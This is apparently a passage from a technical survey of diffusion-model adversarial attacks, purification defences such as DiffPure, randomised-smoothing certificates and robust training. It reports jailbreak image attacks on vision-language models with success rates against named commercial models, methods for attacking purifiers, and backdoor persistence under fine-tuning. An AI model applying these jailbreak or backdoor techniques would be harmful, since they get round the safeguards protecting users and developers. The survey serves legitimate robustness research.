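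AdvDiffVLM (2024) combines gradients from several models and spreads the changes across the picture. It targeted open models, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and commercial ones, such as GPT-4V and Gemini, and ran five to ten times faster than earlier transfer attacks. A second attack, also from 2024, alters Stable Diffusion's cross-attention during sampling. It reportedly transfers well between four image-text models, including CLIP and BLIP, in image search and visual question answering. Alotaibi and Ahmed include neither attack in their comparison of success rates, so their catalogue gives little idea of how often guided images work on commercial models.

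Some attacks use a diffusion model only to generate images. In IDEATOR, a vision-language model devises jailbreak ideas and a text-to-image model illustrates them. HADES combines a generated scene, harmful text hidden in the picture, and an adversarial pixel pattern.

| Attack | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDEATOR | MiniGPT-4 | 94% |
| IDEATOR | InstructBLIP | 88% |
| IDEATOR | LLaVA | 82% |
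| IDEATOR | Chameleon | 75% |
| IDEATOR | GPT-4o | 46% |
| IDEATOR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% |
| HADES | LLaVA-1.5 | 90% |
| HADES | Gemini Pro Vision | 72% |

IDEATOR was much less successful against the two commercial models than against the four open ones. The commercial models' developers have since released several newer generations, so the figures are out of date for current systems. Success here means that the model complied with a harmful request, not that it gave the image a wrong label. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that some papers judge compliance by searching for refusal phrases and others by asking another model.

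Neither attack steers the denoising, so these rates are not evidence about guided sampling. Alotaibi and Ahmed leave testing a guided attack on a standard safety benchmark for vision-language models to future work.

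## Diffusion models as a filter against adversarial images

Purification was invented to protect classifiers, but it can also strip protective perturbations from an owner's pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the method that most later work tests or tries to improve.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure puts a diffusion model trained on clean images in front of an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to each incoming image up to a chosen step t\* of the forward process, runs the reverse process from t\* to 0, and passes the purified image to the classifier.

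In their main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues set t\* at step 100 of 1,000. With the usual linear schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.95 at that step and the noise about 0.32. The noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a pixel by at most 8. The outline of a cat or a truck survives this much noise, and the denoiser fills in the detail.

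DiffPure needs no adversarial examples and doesn't require retraining the classifier. Adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training, so Nie and colleagues expected DiffPure to do better against unforeseen attacks.

The choice of t\* involves a trade-off. Nie and colleagues proved that, as the noise increases, the distribution of attacked pictures moves steadily closer to that of clean ones, so more noise hides an attack better. But noise also destroys the picture. If too little of the cat remains, the denoiser may produce a perfectly natural dog. Their bound on the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the clean one x is, with high probability,

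‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_1 + γ · C_2

where δ is the attacker's change, C_1 and C_2 do not depend on t\*, and γ grows with t\*. Without noise, γ is 0 and the purified picture is simply the attacked one. The right-hand side is never smaller than ‖δ‖, so the bound limits the damage that purification can do, but it doesn't prove that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

When Nie and colleagues raised t\*, which sets the noise level, from 7.5% to 10% of the diffusion process, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, and accuracy under one attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. At much higher noise levels, both figures fall.

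### Attacking through the filter

An attacker using PGD needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input pixels. With DiffPure, that gradient has to pass back through the classifier and then through about 100 runs of the denoiser. Standard backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the number of steps. DiffPure also draws fresh noise each time, so the gradient changes between runs.

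A defence that disrupts the attacker's gradient can look stronger than it is, because adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget but the search doesn't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defences that need a lot of computation benefit from it because testers fall back on approximate gradients that are faster to compute, and random defences benefit because testers optimise against noise that the defence won't use again. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on purifiers and not the photograph-altering attack of the same name in the NatADiff tests, attributes the failure of earlier attack frameworks against diffusion-based purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

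To deal with the defence's random noise, testers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, often 20. The attack uses this average to search for a change to the image that works against a typical draw.

An attacker can avoid the compute-intensive gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), running the real defence forwards but calculating the gradient as if the defence were a simpler function. For a purifier, the simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged, which is reasonable only if purified images stay close to the input images.

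AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to tune, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing bad ones. Nie and colleagues used it with EOT, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. They calculated the gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing intermediate results. The method gives the exact gradient in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

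On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture that used no extra training data reached 65.24%.

### How the score fell

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a different gradient to attack the full defence. They calculated it through a surrogate process, a shortened copy of the defence that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy under each attack and gradient. The 70.64% is the original result, and the other three figures come from Lee and Kim.

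| Attack | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

The better gradient alone lowered the AutoAttack result by seven points, and PGD with the old gradient was a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Combining PGD with the better gradient lowered the result by almost 24 points.

BPDA proved a poor test of this kind of defence when Lee and Kim compared it with gradients taken through the defence itself or through a surrogate. ADP is a purifier built on a related score-based model, GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image, and DISCO does not use diffusion.

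| Defence | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Evaluating GDMP with BPDA also hid a design mistake. The steering is meant to preserve image content, and one version raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%. Under BPDA, this version looked almost as robust as GDMP without steering (74.0% against 75.2%). With the surrogate gradient, its robust accuracy was 6.9%, against 38.4% without steering. Keeping the purified image similar to the input probably also preserves some of the attack.

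*ADBM* (2024), which also proposes its own purifier, reports that an even stronger attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%. That is about five points below the 51.13% that Lee and Kim measured on WideResNet-70-16, and well below the 71.29% in the original DiffPure paper. The 46.84% figure is for a smaller classifier, so it isn't directly comparable. The one-point difference would mean little anyway, because a result of this size measured on 512 images has a margin of error of about four points either way.

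The lowest figures come from tests in which the attacker knows exactly which noise the defence will use. Liu and Wei cite another team that measured 16.8% in this "deterministic white-box" setting, and they measured 23.7% in their own version, which uses the same noise for the attack and the evaluation. The difference could easily come from the details of the purifier, since Liu and Wei's figures at the same noise level range from 10.9% to 34.9% depending on the sampler.

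The 30-point gap between 46.84% and 16.8% is not a reliable measure of the effect of randomness, because the two figures come from different teams whose attackers had different knowledge. Liu and Wei tested both conditions in one set-up, and robust accuracy fell from 71.9% with fresh noise to 23.7% with fixed noise. However, their 71.9% comes from plain PGD, and adding EOT had already lowered it to 59.3%. Other teams used better gradients to bring robust accuracy down to between 40% and 50% without knowing the noise. Much of the 48-point drop therefore reflects the weak attack used to obtain the 71.9% figure.

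### What purification does to a picture

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked pictures further from the clean originals, although moving them closer would be the obvious explanation for its remaining strength. They measured the ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two pictures when each pixel value is a coordinate. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures were on average 1.08 from the clean originals before purification and 3.64 after it. SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with other attacks and samplers, on ImageNet, and when the pictures had harmless random noise added instead of an attack.

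Purification brings attacked images as a group closer to clean ones, as measured by FID. But FID didn't reliably predict which purifiers were more robust, so this can't fully explain their robustness either.

Liu and Wei found that the purifier's own noise affects the result far more than the attacker's change does. To separate the two effects, they purified many slightly altered versions of one picture, which lay about 1.00 from their centre. After purification, the versions lay 3.28 from their centre when each received fresh noise, but only 0.24 when all received the same noise. The purifier therefore shrinks the whole neighbourhood of similar pictures and moves it to a new place that depends on the noise.

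The diffusion model protects the classifier by shrinking the attacker's changes to the image. If changes shrink to 0.23 of their size, an attacker who may change each pixel by 8 levels has roughly the same effect as one limited to 2 levels. The classifier still gives the right answer as long as the clean image, after passing through the diffusion model, is far enough from the boundary with another class.

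The next table gives the shrinkage factor (lower means more shrinkage) and the robust accuracy, both measured with fixed noise. The "reverse only" purifier skips the initial noising step and only denoises.

| Step t\* | DDPM | Reverse only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 / 0.1% | 0.46 / 0.6% | 0.64 / 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 / 8.6% | 0.25 / 18.5% | 0.36 / 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 / 23.7% | 0.20 / 34.9% | 0.28 / 10.9% |
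| 150 | 0.20 / 35.3% | 0.18 / 43.0% | 0.24 / 15.6% |

A stronger squeeze almost always goes with higher accuracy, whichever sampler produced it. Liu and Wei also predicted the accuracy without attacking the purifier. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that fools the bare classifier, then counted the pictures that would survive if the attacker's budget shrank by the measured factor. At step 100, they predicted 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for reverse only (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%).

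Two of the three predictions are too high. One likely reason is that Liu and Wei measured the shrinkage with random changes, while an attacker can look for the changes that shrink least. The method is still a useful check on the usual tests because it doesn't depend on calculating the gradient through the purifier.

#### Where the squeeze comes from

A simplified model shows why denoising has this effect. Suppose that natural pictures follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² along some direction. One denoising step of size h moves a picture towards the mean:

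x → x − h · (x − μ)/σ²

If two pictures differ by η in that direction, they differ by (1 − h/σ²) · η after the step. With h = 0.5, the difference halves where the variance σ² is 1 but shrinks by only 5% where it is 10. Denoising therefore shrinks differences most in directions where natural pictures hardly vary, and repeated steps strengthen the effect. The noise added at the start contributes little, because adding the same noise to both pictures leaves their difference almost unchanged.

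Natural images vary a lot in relatively few directions. A faint pixel pattern lies mostly outside those directions, so purification shrinks it but preserves changes that follow natural variation. By this account, purification should do little against adversarial images that a diffusion model has generated to look natural, such as those from AdvDiff and NatADiff.

### Can a defender count on chance?

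Nie and colleagues treated randomness as part of the defence. When they replaced their random sampler with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they concluded that randomness makes a purifier harder to attack. Liu and Wei agree, but they count only the accuracy that remains with fixed noise as genuine robustness and treat the rest as gradient masking.

An attacker who uses EOT optimises a change against the average over many noise draws, but the defence then uses a single new draw. Liu and Wei compared the EOT change with the change that PGD finds when it knows the actual noise. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.17, compared with 0.08 between changes tuned to two different noise draws. On this measure, EOT is only slightly better than tuning the change to the wrong noise draw.

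They explain the consequences with a geometric model in which all changes of a given size form a sphere and the harmful ones form a cap around one direction. A change works only if it points close enough to the centre of the cap. They tested this on a bare classifier with 1,000 pictures by gradually turning a random change towards the adversarial one. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn, as the geometric model predicts. An EOT attack that points elsewhere can fail even though harmful changes exist.

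The defender can reply that no real attacker, even one with white-box access, knows the noise in advance. If the defender draws fresh noise each time and keeps it secret, the 23.7% figure doesn't apply to any real attacker.

The main question is whether a better attack would need to know the noise. An attacker who knows the noise can do everything that one who doesn't can, so the fixed-noise result is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, to the extent that PGD finds the best changes. The best known attack without this knowledge gives an upper bound, which better attacks have already lowered from about 71% to the forties. Liu and Wei expect it to fall further if EOT uses many more draws, but this is an extrapolation because none of the attacks they tested had a similarity between 0.2 and 1.

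Randomness is also a weak defence if the attacker can try again. Suppose an altered image fools the system on 20% of noise draws. The system will usually classify the image correctly in a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the system at least once.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, suggest evaluating a random defence by purifying each picture 50 times and averaging the classifier's scores. The answer is then nearly the same every time, so resubmitting a picture no longer helps the attacker, and the EOT attack now targets the same average that the test measures. A similar average over random noise underlies the provable guarantees for classifiers with a denoiser in front.

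Averaging over repeated purifications reinforces the more common answer. In tests by Du and colleagues, it raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered its robust accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%. It also takes 50 times as much computation. A defender who purifies only once can't assume the stability of the averaged version and may be vulnerable to repeated attempts.

### Exact gradients

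MEFA makes the exact gradient affordable by checkpointing. During purification, the attacker saves only the picture and the noise at each step and discards the other intermediate results. The gradient calculation then works backwards, one step at a time. It recalculates step t from the saved picture and applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t

The result agrees with the ordinary calculation up to rounding errors, but only one step at a time has to be in the graphics card's memory. Recalculating the steps roughly doubles the computing time, and one experiment on DiffPure with 510 pictures took nine days on a workstation with three small graphics cards.

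The table compares the results with earlier ones that used approximate gradients. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The energy-based purifier is an older defence that moves a picture towards more natural ones in 1,500 small random steps.

| Defence | Approximate gradient | Exact gradient, one purification | Exact gradient, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
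| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 24% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 33% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.80% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

The approximate figures for DiffPure are those Nie and colleagues originally reported. The figure for the energy-based purifier comes from a BPDA attack by Du and colleagues. They retrained the purifier with smoother activation functions because the original ones gave PGD no useful gradient. The ImageNet results are based on 100 images, so their margin of error is eight or nine points.

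Du and colleagues also found that careless scoring can make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure, but when Du and colleagues ran the attack themselves and rescored the altered images with 50 purifications each, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run gives a wrong answer, because the error may come from an unlucky noise draw and the next draw may get the same image right.

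#### What is left of DiffPure

Purification still protects the classifier in the exact results. Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of 0.1% at step 10, where purification does almost nothing, so a score above 40% is a large improvement on an undefended classifier.

DiffPure no longer beats adversarial training. In tests by Lee and Kim, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 reached 66.0% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, over 20 points more than DiffPure's exact result. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 39.1%, compared with 22% to 24% for DiffPure.

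Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure improves an adversarially trained classifier. Lee and Kim, using the surrogate gradient, found that it makes such a classifier worse. One scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% behind a purifier that adds noise up to step 100, and 53.0% with noise up to step 200.

Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier that processes a picture eight times, gently at first and then with more noise, and averages ten such runs. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier. They tested it with surrogate gradients, which overstated DiffPure's robustness by about eight points when Du and colleagues tried them. Such gradients may be even less accurate for the improved purifier because it has a longer chain of steps. Against a defence with three or five rounds of purification, Lee and Kim found that attacks worked best when they simulated only two or three, which suggests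 that the gradient deteriorates as the chain gets longer.

The claim about unforeseen attacks remains largely untested. Nie and colleagues reported 55.0% robust accuracy against an attack that slightly bends the picture instead of changing its colours, compared with 4.8% for a classifier trained only against pixel changes. They also used the adjoint method for this test, so the 55.0% is probably too high.

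The evidence for purification is better against attacks with a small ℓ2 budget. A budget of 0.5 is about half the distance that the stronger pixel attacks moved images in Liu and Wei's tests. At that budget, the originally reported robust accuracy was 78.6%. Using exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 70.0% with one purification and 77.7% with 50.

A purifier also needs training on the kind of image it protects. When Du and colleagues trained one on photographs of food and used it for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the exact attack was only 7.7%. A purifier trained on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reached 37.9%, slightly better than the 35.5% of a comparable one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

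### Newer filters

In *NADD* (2026), Nguyen, Ta and colleagues add much more noise than DiffPure, both at the start and during denoising. They point out that the theorem about converging distributions doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. NADD therefore corrects the image during denoising so that it ends up inside a ring around the input. The image must move far enough to leave the wrong class, since an adversarial example usually sits just inside that class's border, but not so far that it could turn into something else.

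Nguyen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet against AutoAttack, about two percentage points above the previous best. Their method takes 1.08 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier. That is about 43 times faster, although they claim 47 times.

NADD's speed also helps with testing. With fewer than 38 denoising steps, attackers can calculate the full gradient directly, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the result doesn't depend on gradient masking. However, AutoAttack is the test that overstated DiffPure's robustness by almost 17 points compared with PGD and EOT. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the additional noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, Liu and Wei wouldn't count part of the gain as robustness, and a test with fixed noise would show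 how large that part is.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal to find and remove an attack. A masked autoencoder hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the visible ones, using attention to decide which patches are relevant. It reconstructed adversarial pictures much less accurately than clean ones that looked almost the same, because its attention had shifted to distant, unrelated patches. Dou and colleagues also proved that the reconstruction error on adversarial pictures has a lower bound that rises with the size of this shift.

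AMRM-Pure changes the input image to reduce the shift in attention before classification. One version uses a masked autoencoder and another uses a diffusion transformer trained on masked images. Dou and colleagues report the best results so far on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AMRM-Pure solves an optimisation problem for each image, so computing the exact gradient requires differentiating through every step of the solution. Tests that approximate this gradient could overestimate the method's robust accuracy, as happened with DiffPure.

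## Certified robustness and robust training with diffusion models

DiffPure's measured robustness fell each time someone found a better attack. A better attack can't invalidate a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated size limit alters a model's prediction on a given input. Certificates for large image classifiers usually come from randomised smoothing, which can use the same diffusion models as DiffPure.

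### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's answer stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

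Here p is the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class, and it must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. About 90% of standard normal draws lie below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the resulting bounds depend only on p and the distance r between the images, whatever the classifier. The winning class keeps a share of at least

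Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst. A change of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, and another class could then win.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender uses the votes to estimate a lower confidence bound. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, p is at least 0.890 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.61. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies shows only that p is at least 0.9993 at the same confidence, which limits the radius to 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Certifying larger changes takes more copies or more noise, and more noise obscures more of the image.

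### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. It classified 8.4% of images correctly, compared with 63.4% for one trained on noisy images. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids training a classifier on noisy images by putting a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier to remove the noise. The randomized smoothing guarantee holds for any base classifier, so it also covers the two models combined.

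A diffusion model suits this job because its training consists of removing Gaussian noise. Smoothing produces x + σ · ε, while the model expects √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. Multiplying the smoothed image by √ᾱ_t makes the two match at the step where

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1, and the step with matching noise has ᾱ_t = 0.5. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this is about step 260 of 1,000, much noisier than DiffPure's step 100.

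The denoiser then runs only once. From its noise estimate ε̂ it calculates the clean picture directly:

x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂ ) / √ᾱ_t

The full reverse process gives sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and tends to invent details, which may belong to another class. A deterministic sampler avoids the fresh noise. With σ = 0.5, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it runs the denoiser 35 times per copy.

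Training on many noise levels makes diffusion models better denoisers. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model only on noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had denoised. At the same noise level, accuracy was 72.3% with a model trained on the full range of noise.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. The best earlier results were 57.0% and 44.6%.

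The certified accuracies of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at a radius of 1.0 come from different noise levels. The first uses σ = 0.25, which gives zero certified accuracy at 1.0 because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 0.80. The second uses σ = 0.5, which gives 67.8% at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also falls, from 88.6% for the classifier alone to 82.8% with σ = 0.25 and 77.1% with σ = 0.5.

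The denoiser helps less at larger radii, where the images are noisier. Carlini and colleagues claim to outperform specially trained models up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison an earlier method does slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed the two-model method, which denoises an image before classifying it, at 3 minutes and 52 seconds to certify one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 134 days on one graphics card. Lei and colleagues instead trained a single network to predict the class directly from the noisy image. A smaller version of this network took 6 seconds per image and had slightly higher certified accuracy in their tests (62.6% against 61.0% at a radius of 0.5).

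Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model and retrained the classifier. Substituting the noisy image into the formula for x̂ gives

x̂ = x + √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε̂)

so the error in the denoised picture is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by the noise level. They used a PGD-like step to find noise that makes the classifier err after denoising, then trained the classifier on those pictures.

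| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 100 |

The last row has the highest figures, but with 100 images the margin of error is about nine points, so the lead at 0.5 could be due to chance. The gains at 1.0 and 1.5 are larger. In their own runs, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 62% and 54% at the first two radii for the method without retraining, and 68% and 59% after training the classifier on ordinary denoised images.

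Some faster methods report much higher certified accuracy, but their results may not be certificates. Lin and colleagues replace the thousands of noisy copies with a formula that approximates the classifier's response to noise. Using a classifier trained without noise, they report a certified accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. When such a classifier was tested with actual noisy copies, its accuracy was only 8.4% even at radius zero. The formula assumes small noise and can be far off at σ = 0.5, so the 81.1% applies to the approximation, not to the classifier that the theorem covers.

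### Training on generated images

Diffusion models can also supply images for adversarial training, which suffers from robust overfitting: robustness on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that millions of images from a generator trained only on the original training set reduce this problem.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

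| Generated pictures | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with feature alignment | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

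The runs also differ in network and in training length, from 200 to 2,400 epochs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The last row is Huang and colleagues' own method. While the classifier trains on an adversarial picture, an extra loss pulls its internal features towards those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same picture with some ordinary noise added. The diffusion model is used only during training, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Replacing the diffusion features with those of a classifier trained on noisy pictures gave worse results than leaving out the extra loss, which suggests that learning to generate images matters.

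Their 72.03% is the highest figure in that comparison, but it may not be the overall record because the comparison omits the models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. That group studied how far larger models and more data could raise robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes what appears to be their finding that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. One reason is that some images altered within the budget also fool people, so the original label is no longer a fair test.

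It is less clear why generated pictures help robust training, since they can't add information the generator didn't get from the original photographs. Most researchers attribute the benefit to the pictures' quality. Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main factor, and cite a finding that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones.

Adversarial training achieves higher robust accuracy than smoothing, but without a certified guarantee. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Huang and colleagues' best model reached 73.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 65.5%. A stronger attack could lower the first figure but not the second. The adversarially trained model needs only one forward pass per image, whereas smoothing needs thousands.

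### The generator as classifier

A diffusion model that takes a label as input can classify pictures without a separate classifier. The method adds noise to the picture, asks the model to estimate that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

ŷ = the label y that minimises E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

For a photograph of a cat, the label "cat" should help the model predict the noise better than "truck" does. By Bayes' theorem, if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label is the one under which the picture is most probable. The denoising error approximately measures that probability.

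Huang and colleagues cite studies that found diffusion classifiers robust to adversarial examples, less dependent on misleading cues such as the background, and prone to errors similar to those people make. However, these classifiers need a lot of computation. With 100 noise draws per label, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the denoiser on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 100,000 on ImageNet, which has a thousand. In 2024, Chen and colleagues combined a diffusion classifier with randomised smoothing to obtain robustness certificates, which adds the computation needed for voting.

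A related method trains a small classifier on a frozen diffusion model's features and relies on random noise at inference. When Huang and colleagues attacked it with EOT, its robust accuracy dropped substantially, much as DiffPure's did. With the noise fixed, diffusion features withstood small changes better than an ordinary classifier's features but still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

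### What a certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to one input. The 71.1% on ImageNet was measured on 1,000 photographs with known labels. A new photograph needs its own vote, which shows how stable the answer is but not whether it is right. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

The certificate also uses one norm and one radius. Changing each of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to 0.4 brightness levels on ImageNet, or 2.9 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Liu and Wei point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance even though it looks the same.

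Finally, the proof applies to one fixed model, so any change to the classifier, the denoiser or σ requires a new vote. A certified model can still contain a backdoor. Suppose an image of a stop sign has a certified radius of 0.64 and an attacker adds an 8 by 8 pixel square. If the square changes each of its 192 values by 0.5, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 6.9, more than ten times the radius. The altered image could have its own certificate for the attacker's label.

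### Guarantees for generators

Smoothing needs an answer that copies can vote on, and two generated pictures almost never match. A defender could instead use a judge that decides whether each picture contains, say, nudity, and then bound how often it says yes. A majority vote is of little use here, because even a rare harmful picture matters, but the same theorem also limits how far a small probability can rise:

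Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

Suppose an image editor produces a forbidden picture for 1% of the noisy copies of an input, where the noise has σ = 0.5. No change of length 0.3 to that input could then raise the rate above about 4%. The guarantee would depend on how accurately a judge identifies forbidden pictures, and Komaei Koma and colleagues' three judges of nudity disagreed widely about the same model.

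A second obstacle for text-to-image models is their input, because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text about a picture, where Gaussian noise can still be added to the picture. Its conclusion describes finding a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" as an open problem. *ProTIP* (2024) verifies text-to-image models against random perturbations, giving a probability of failure that is much less informative about an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

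Smoothing cannot guarantee that a generator has no backdoor, because it covers only a small region around an input the defender already has, and the guarantee would have to cover every possible trigger, including those far from any ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof also rules out a general procedure for certifying that a model is clean.

*Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies that a watermark, planted by the owner of a text-to-image model to help prove ownership, stays in the model. Such methods add noise to the weights instead of the input and certify that the watermark survives any change to the weights within a certain region. Earlier versions were designed for small classifiers. Diffusion models are harder because the noise must not spoil the pictures, and because they learn to estimate noise across a continuous range of images instead of separating a few classes. The guarantee does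 not cover a thief who changes the weights by more than the certified amount. An attacker could also use the same mathematics to work out how much fine-tuning a backdoor would survive.

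## Measuring attacks and defences when the output is an image

An image generator gives no label to check, so researchers have to make several choices before they can report a success rate. Different choices can produce very different figures for the same attack. The SemBD paper reports a 100% success rate for EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5. BackdoorDM, by Lin and colleagues, reports 61% with one way of judging the pictures and 37% with another.

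### From prompts to a percentage

Suppose a team wants to know how often a backdoor makes a generator draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. They write prompts that contain the trigger and generate pictures from them with one or more random seeds. They then identify which pictures show a cat, usually with software, and report that share as the attack success rate (ASR), along with a measure of how well the model handles ordinary prompts.

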